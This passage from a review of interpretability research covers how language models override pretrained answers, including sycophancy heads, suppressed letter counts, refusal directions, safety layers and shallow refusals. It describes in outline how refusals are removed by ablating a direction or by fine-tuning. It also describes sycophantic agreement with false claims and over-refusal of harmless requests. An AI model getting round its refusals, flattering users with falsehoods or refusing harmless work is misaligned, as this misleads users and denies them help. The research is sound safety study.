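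In models with 70 billion parameters, silencing these heads no longer had a clear effect, probably because others carry the same information. Pandey could still raise agreement in Llama 3.3 70B by 27 points by removing the direction in the residual stream that separates wrong claims from right ones. Unmodified, this model agreed with wrong users only 3.5% of the time, compared with 39% for Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same pretrained weights but different post-training. The overlap between the two rankings hardly differed, at 51 of the top 72 heads compared with 57. Meta evidently changed how the model responds to false claims without needing a new way to detect them.

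Models may represent agreement about opinions, where no answer is correct, differently from agreement with factual errors. Pandey found that the two involved many of the same heads, but that the heads wrote in nearly perpendicular directions. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, found that the difference depends on the model. They trained probes to recognise when a model had given in to a user, either on a fact or on an opinion, and then tested each probe on the other kind. The probes scored 0.87 and 0.91 in Gemma 3 12B, but only 0.61 and 0.70 in Llama 3.1 8B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Steering vectors for the two kinds had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama.

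The two papers tested different models and used different methods. Pandey read the network's state before it answered, while Baez and colleagues read it afterward, when the state may also reflect the wording of the reply. Still, their results make it risky to treat sycophancy as a single override in one location. In Llama, a separate steering vector for each kind of sycophancy reduced agreement on opinions to 7%, compared with 14% for a single combined vector, before too many replies became unclear.

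### Counts that fail to reach the output

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) also use the idea of late suppression, but for a task with no misleading prompt. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, they asked open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how many times a letter occurs in a word. The right count was always 1, 2 or 3, and most models did little better than guessing. Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1".

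A simple probe could nevertheless read the correct count from the network's state at the end of the word, with more than 80% accuracy in most layers. It was less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, so some of the information was lost on the way. Under the lens, the wrong answer gained on the correct one in the last two layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the main contributions to this shift were 9 percentage points from the last layer's attention heads and 8 from its feed-forward block. Patching gave some support for this, since one head in the last layer consistently made the right answer less likely.

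Datta and colleagues interpret this as late layers suppressing an answer that the model has already computed. However, the lens results come from about 100 prompts that the model answered wrongly, so the wrong number has to be ahead at the end of every run. If neither number had much probability earlier, the gap could only open late. A probe may also be able to read a count that was never the model's leading candidate.

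If their interpretation is right, a default answer such as "1" displaces the computed one, which is the opposite of an override. The experiment is evidence against the idea that these mistakes come from a lack of representational capacity, because even the smaller networks contained the information they did not use.

### Replacing the default or preventing it

A late change from one answer to another suggests that the model computes the default first and then replaces it. Pandey describes a study by Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt that fits this account better than any of the experiments above. The models in that study were given examples with false labels and then had to label a new example. Intermediate layers arrived at the correct label, and later attention heads copied the false label from the examples.

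But lateness alone is poor evidence that an answer replaced the default, because ordinary answers also become readable late. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) found conflicts that the network settles before it has fully retrieved the default. They gave seven models that accept both text and images a false statement about a celebrity, building or artwork, followed by a question that either named the subject or showed a picture of it. The table gives the percentage of questions about who made an artwork that the models answered with the stored answer. This was one of the cases where the results for names and pictures differed most.

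| Model | Named in text | Shown in a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.6 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.1 | 6.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 25.9 | 74.5 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 37.4 | 84.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 4.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 24.2 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 14.5 | 24.5 |

To explain the difference, the researchers blocked attention from the subject's name to the false statement, starting from the first layer. The smallest model in each family then shifted strongly towards the stored answer. Holding the outputs of the fact-retrieving parts at their original values removed most of this shift. Attention to the false statement had therefore been preventing those parts from supplying the stored fact. With pictures, the same block had little effect. Paraselli and colleagues argue that the network takes several layers to recognise what a picture shows, and by then it is too late to stop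 the stored fact from being retrieved.

On this account, a shortage of layers causes the override to fail. Prompting the models to reason in writing barely reduced the gap, though, which is surprising if the only problem is that recognition finishes too late. These results apply to conflicts between memory and text. When an image contradicts what a model has stored, *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) reports that a few heads in the upper layers determine which one the model follows.

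Even when a model replaces its default answer in late layers, those layers might not have done anything useful otherwise. The heads in a layer work in parallel, so a few can process "Rome" while the rest do something else. In Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4, Pandey found that one or two heads were enough to restore the model's usual level of agreement with users. None of these experiments gave the model a second problem to solve during the conflict, so they can't show whether the override left it with less capacity for other work.

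## Where trained overrides sit in the network and whether they use up layers

When a prompt says that the capital of France is Rome, attention heads can copy the claim from the text. A trained override has to come from the weights, and the layers it sits in may determine whether the network still computes its old answer first.

### A small addition to an old ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained small transformers to count letters in a string. In one version, pretraining consisted almost entirely of counting the letter *a*. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to count *b*, using strings that always had one more *b* than *a*, so the model could answer correctly by counting *a* and adding 1.

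The models used this shortcut and failed on strings where the two counts were unrelated. Their accuracy at counting a also collapsed. But when the researchers removed 5 to 15 neurons, the models could count a again and got worse at counting b. A linear probe could still recover the number of a's from the internal states. Jain and colleagues call the small added part a *wrapper* and often found it in the second half of the network. Fine-tuning at a learning rate ten times higher did more lasting damage to the old ability.

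A model can therefore seem to have forgotten something that its weights still contain. This might explain some of the forgetting that Clemente and colleagues saw after training on contradictions, although they did not look for a wrapper.

The counting experiment also unusually favored a wrapper, because the model could calculate each new answer from the old one. It couldn't do that if it had to replace "Paris" with "Rome". Jain and colleagues' other experiment is closer to a typical override. They trained models to write children's stories with features such as plot twists, then fine-tuned them to leave twists out. Under one form of fine-tuning, the share of stories with a twist fell to 12%, the same as for a model that had never seen twists in pretraining. When both models were then trained to write twists, the first reached 56% after 30 steps and the second reached 31%. Nearly all the reported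 percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from as few as 16 stories. Probes still detected the feature after fine-tuning, which also suggests that fine-tuning hadn't erased it.

### Refusals and a single direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied refusal in the residual streams of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they found a direction separating harmful requests from harmless ones by comparing the model's average internal state on each. Removing this direction from the internal states mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B replied that yoga could be dangerous when asked about its health benefits.

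If refusals used capacity that other tasks need, removing the direction should raise scores on those tasks. The table gives the change in points for the largest model of each family. ARC consists of school science questions, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
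| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

The 15 changes on the first three tests average −0.02 points, so removing the models' ability to refuse freed nothing that these tests could detect. The models could also no longer use that direction for anything else, so their other abilities can't have depended on it much.

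The experiment is weak evidence about damage from safety training, because removing one direction leaves all the other weight changes in place. It also doesn't measure the loss while a model is refusing, because ordinary benchmarks contain few harmful requests. In the one model where Arditi and colleagues checked, the direction was strongly active on harmful requests and much less active on harmless ones.

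One direction takes up about 0.02% of a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, but it can still disturb features whose directions overlap with it. If a refusal adds a vector 10 units long, a feature with a random direction, which typically overlaps by 0.016, would change by about 0.16 units. A related feature with an overlap of 0.3, perhaps one for danger, would change by 3 units. This could explain why TruthfulQA was the only benchmark on which every model's score fell. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions, which cover conspiracies and stereotypes, are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

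Later work has found more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, such as refusing for safety, for lack of ability or because a request was unclear, and found a different direction for each. But steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing more and wrongly refusing harmless requests. The paper attributes this to a shared core of features, alongside others that affect the style of the refusal. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Wollschläger and others in which families of directions could control refusals. Even so, eleven directions at right angles to one another would take up only 0.3% of a 4,096-dimensional stream.

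*Minionese* also describes a study by Zhao and others that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, the first at the end of the user's request and the second at the tokens that follow it. Some attacks stopped a model from refusing although it still registered the request as harmful. Refusing may therefore take two consecutive steps, which would use some depth even if they need very little width.

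### Safety layers

To find where chat models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, Li, Yao and colleagues (*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, 2024) measured the angle between a model's internal states on two different requests. They compared pairs of harmless requests with pairs of one harmless and one harmful request. In the first layers of four chat models, the angles were similar for both kinds of pair. A gap opened in the middle layers and then levelled off. Three of the models had published pretrained versions, which showed no noticeable gap at any layer.

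The researchers then strengthened or weakened groups of neighbouring layers and counted how many of 721 harmless but dangerous-sounding questions the model refused. Phi-3-mini normally refused 270. Weakening layers 11 to 15 by 20% lowered this to 149, and strengthening them by 20% raised it to 368. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, changing layers 6 to 14 had the strongest effect. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's rank-1 refusals also worked best in the middle of the network.

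The exact boundaries are uncertain. Strengthening layers 6 to 14 of Llama 2 raised refusals from 169 to 297, but including layer 5 reduced them to 189. If layer 5 had nothing to do with refusals, strengthening it should have made little difference, so the method probably disturbs the network in other ways too.

Freezing the safety layers during fine-tuning gives better evidence that they matter. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on harmless financial conversations raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 6% to 44%. With the safety layers frozen, the share rose only to 10%, and the model learned the new task about as well. Freezing other groups of layers gave no such protection. Freezing the safety layers worked less well when the training data included harmful examples. When 200 of the 1,200 training examples were harmful, Llama 2 answered 68% of harmful requests with the layers frozen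 and 94% without. Changes elsewhere in the network can evidently cancel a refusal.

Li and colleagues conclude from the missing gap that pretrained models can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The missing gap doesn't establish this, because a difference in only a few directions barely changes the angle between two whole states. Later training may have amplified a distinction already present in the pretrained model.

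The safety layers also process ordinary language. When the researchers strengthened layers 7 to 12 of Llama 3 by 50%, the model answered a question about how to kill time with repeated nonsense about smiling. A layer's many heads and neurons can handle safety and ordinary language at the same time.

### The first few words of a refusal

A refusal may also need the override only for its first few tokens. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared chat models with their pretrained versions on harmful answers to 330 requests. The KL divergence between the two versions was much higher at the first few tokens than later. The chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96% of its answers to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

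The researchers then gave the pretrained models the opening words of a refusal and let them continue. The table shows the percentage of answers that another model judged harmful.

| Opening words supplied | Llama 2 7B, pretrained | Gemma 7B, pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

After "I cannot", the pretrained prior favours a refusal. Qi and colleagues quote one refusal that is 325 tokens long. If only its first five tokens went against the default, the override would operate in 1.5% of the forward passes. The weakness of such a short override is that an answer that starts by complying tends to keep complying. Further training that undid the refusals also changed the first few tokens most.

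Other training can make the override reach further into a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a staged training method and measured how strongly models suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. Average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens was 9.0, compared with 3.3 after standard preference training. If overriding a default harms performance at each token, the staged method should do more harm than standard preference training.

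Models may also detect harm without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers. The model's internal states showed the harm much more clearly at these markers than at the answer's own words, and the signal at the markers grew clearer as the answer got longer. So even when an override is shallow, later forward passes may still be able to recognise harm.

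### Whether a network has layers to spare

Gupta and colleagues found that models answer multiple-choice questions in two phases. In roughly the first half of the network, the permitted answers, such as A to D, become the top-ranked outputs. In the second half, the model chooses among them. The researchers confirmed this by copying an internal state from a question about sentiment, where the answer is "positive" or "negative", into a run on a question with lettered options. The model still answered with a letter when the copied state came from an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it came from a late one.

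In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) used the logit lens on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to find the layer at which the final choice rises most sharply in the ranking. The table shows what the models would have scored on 100 common-sense questions if they had stopped at different points in the network.

| Model | Layer of the sharpest rise | Accuracy just before | Accuracy at that layer | Final accuracy |
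|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% |

Qwen's final layers do not seem necessary, at least for choosing a letter, while Llama's last 14 layers still add 17 points. The sharp rise may only show where the network turns an answer into a letter, since the lens would not detect an answer represented in another form.

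Fine-tuning with LoRA did not move this layer in Qwen or Llama. But it trained the models to answer the same kinds of question correctly, so they had no strong default to override. The layer might still move if the training answers contradicted what the models learned in pretraining.

Gupta and colleagues found that in multi-token answers such as "New York City", the first token needed the most layers and the rest became predictable at much earlier layers. An override that changes the start of an answer, as a refusal does, therefore acts where the network is already using most of its depth. Later tokens should leave more layers available for other work.

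### Why the position of a layer matters

Two-step questions are a harder test. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) cites a finding that a network needs at least two or three layers to complete a two-step chain internally, and *Opening the Black Box* (2026) calls depth the main bottleneck for reasoning without written steps. A 32-layer model has many times that minimum, yet Biran and colleagues found that such models can often recall both facts but still fail to combine them.

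Biran and colleagues suggest that these failures occur because layers aren't interchangeable. They copied the model's internal states into a separate prompt that made it name and describe whatever each state represented. If a question asks for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", for example, the intermediate answer is John Lennon. The intermediate answer first became readable at layer 9 on average when Llama 3 8B answered correctly, and at layer 12 when it failed. Twenty layers remained after layer 12, but they may not have included the ones that could look up Lennon's spouse.

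On this account, copying a later state back into an earlier layer repaired some failures because fact retrieval in the earlier layers could then run a second time. But a 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs of layers to try, so some of the repairs may have been chance effects of disturbing the network.

The order of the steps is less strict than this suggests. *Layer-Order Inversion* reports that at the last word of a two-step question, Llama 3's final answer became readable at layer 10 on average and the intermediate answer at layer 12. With four-step questions, the final answer appeared around layer 4 and the intermediate ones between layers 6 and 19. Biran and colleagues' figures show a similar reversal at the last word in three of their six models. Their evidence for a sequence comes mainly from the earlier word that completes the first step, where the intermediate answer appears much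 sooner. A model might also reach some final answers by association, without working through the steps.

### Overrides in two-step questions

Suppose a model trained to treat Rome as the capital of France has to name the river that runs through the French capital, without writing anything first. If the network retrieves "Rome" directly, the override is parallel and takes no extra layers. If the network has to retrieve "Paris" first and then replace it with "Rome", the override is serial and delays the step that finds the river.

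Let f be the layer at which the first step finishes, k the number of extra layers the override takes, and m the last layer at which the network can start looking up rivers. The model succeeds only if

f + k ≤ m

Suppose f is normally distributed across questions, with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 3, and m is 14. Then about 95% of questions meet the deadline when k is 0, but only about 75% do when k is 3. Because the deadline is in the middle of the network, a delay of 3 layers can cause many failures even though the last layers have spare capacity. If layers were interchangeable, losing 3 out of 32 would affect only the problems that need the most layers.

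The effect also depends on what the override changes.

| What the override changes | If the network retrieves the new answer directly | If the network replaces the old answer |
|---|---|---|
| The first step (the capital) | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy falls, unless the model can write "Rome" first |
| The final answer (the river) | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy falls only if the last layers are already busy |
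| Something separate, such as the tone | Accuracy stays the same unless directions overlap | Accuracy probably changes little, because both can proceed at once |

Jain and colleagues' letter-counting wrapper belongs in the second row because it changes a finished count near the end. Refusals probably don't involve a replacement, because the network can recognise a harmful request and begin "I cannot" without first working out the harmful answer. This fits the location of refusals in the early and middle layers. Neither case shows what happens when a model has to reason further from an overridden fact.

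None of these studies combined a trained override with a two-step question, and no published experiment appears to have done so, though one may exist. Such an experiment would need two versions of the same model, one trained on false facts and the other on equally unfamiliar facts that contradict nothing. Each question should combine one of these facts with one from pretraining, because models are bad at combining two newly learned facts anyway. If the override is serial, the model trained on false facts should fail more often, and "Rome" should become readable at a later layer than the new answers in the other model. Copying later states back into earlier layers should then correct more of its failures. If both models fail equally often and their answers appear at the same depth, overriding the pretrained fact takes no extra layers.
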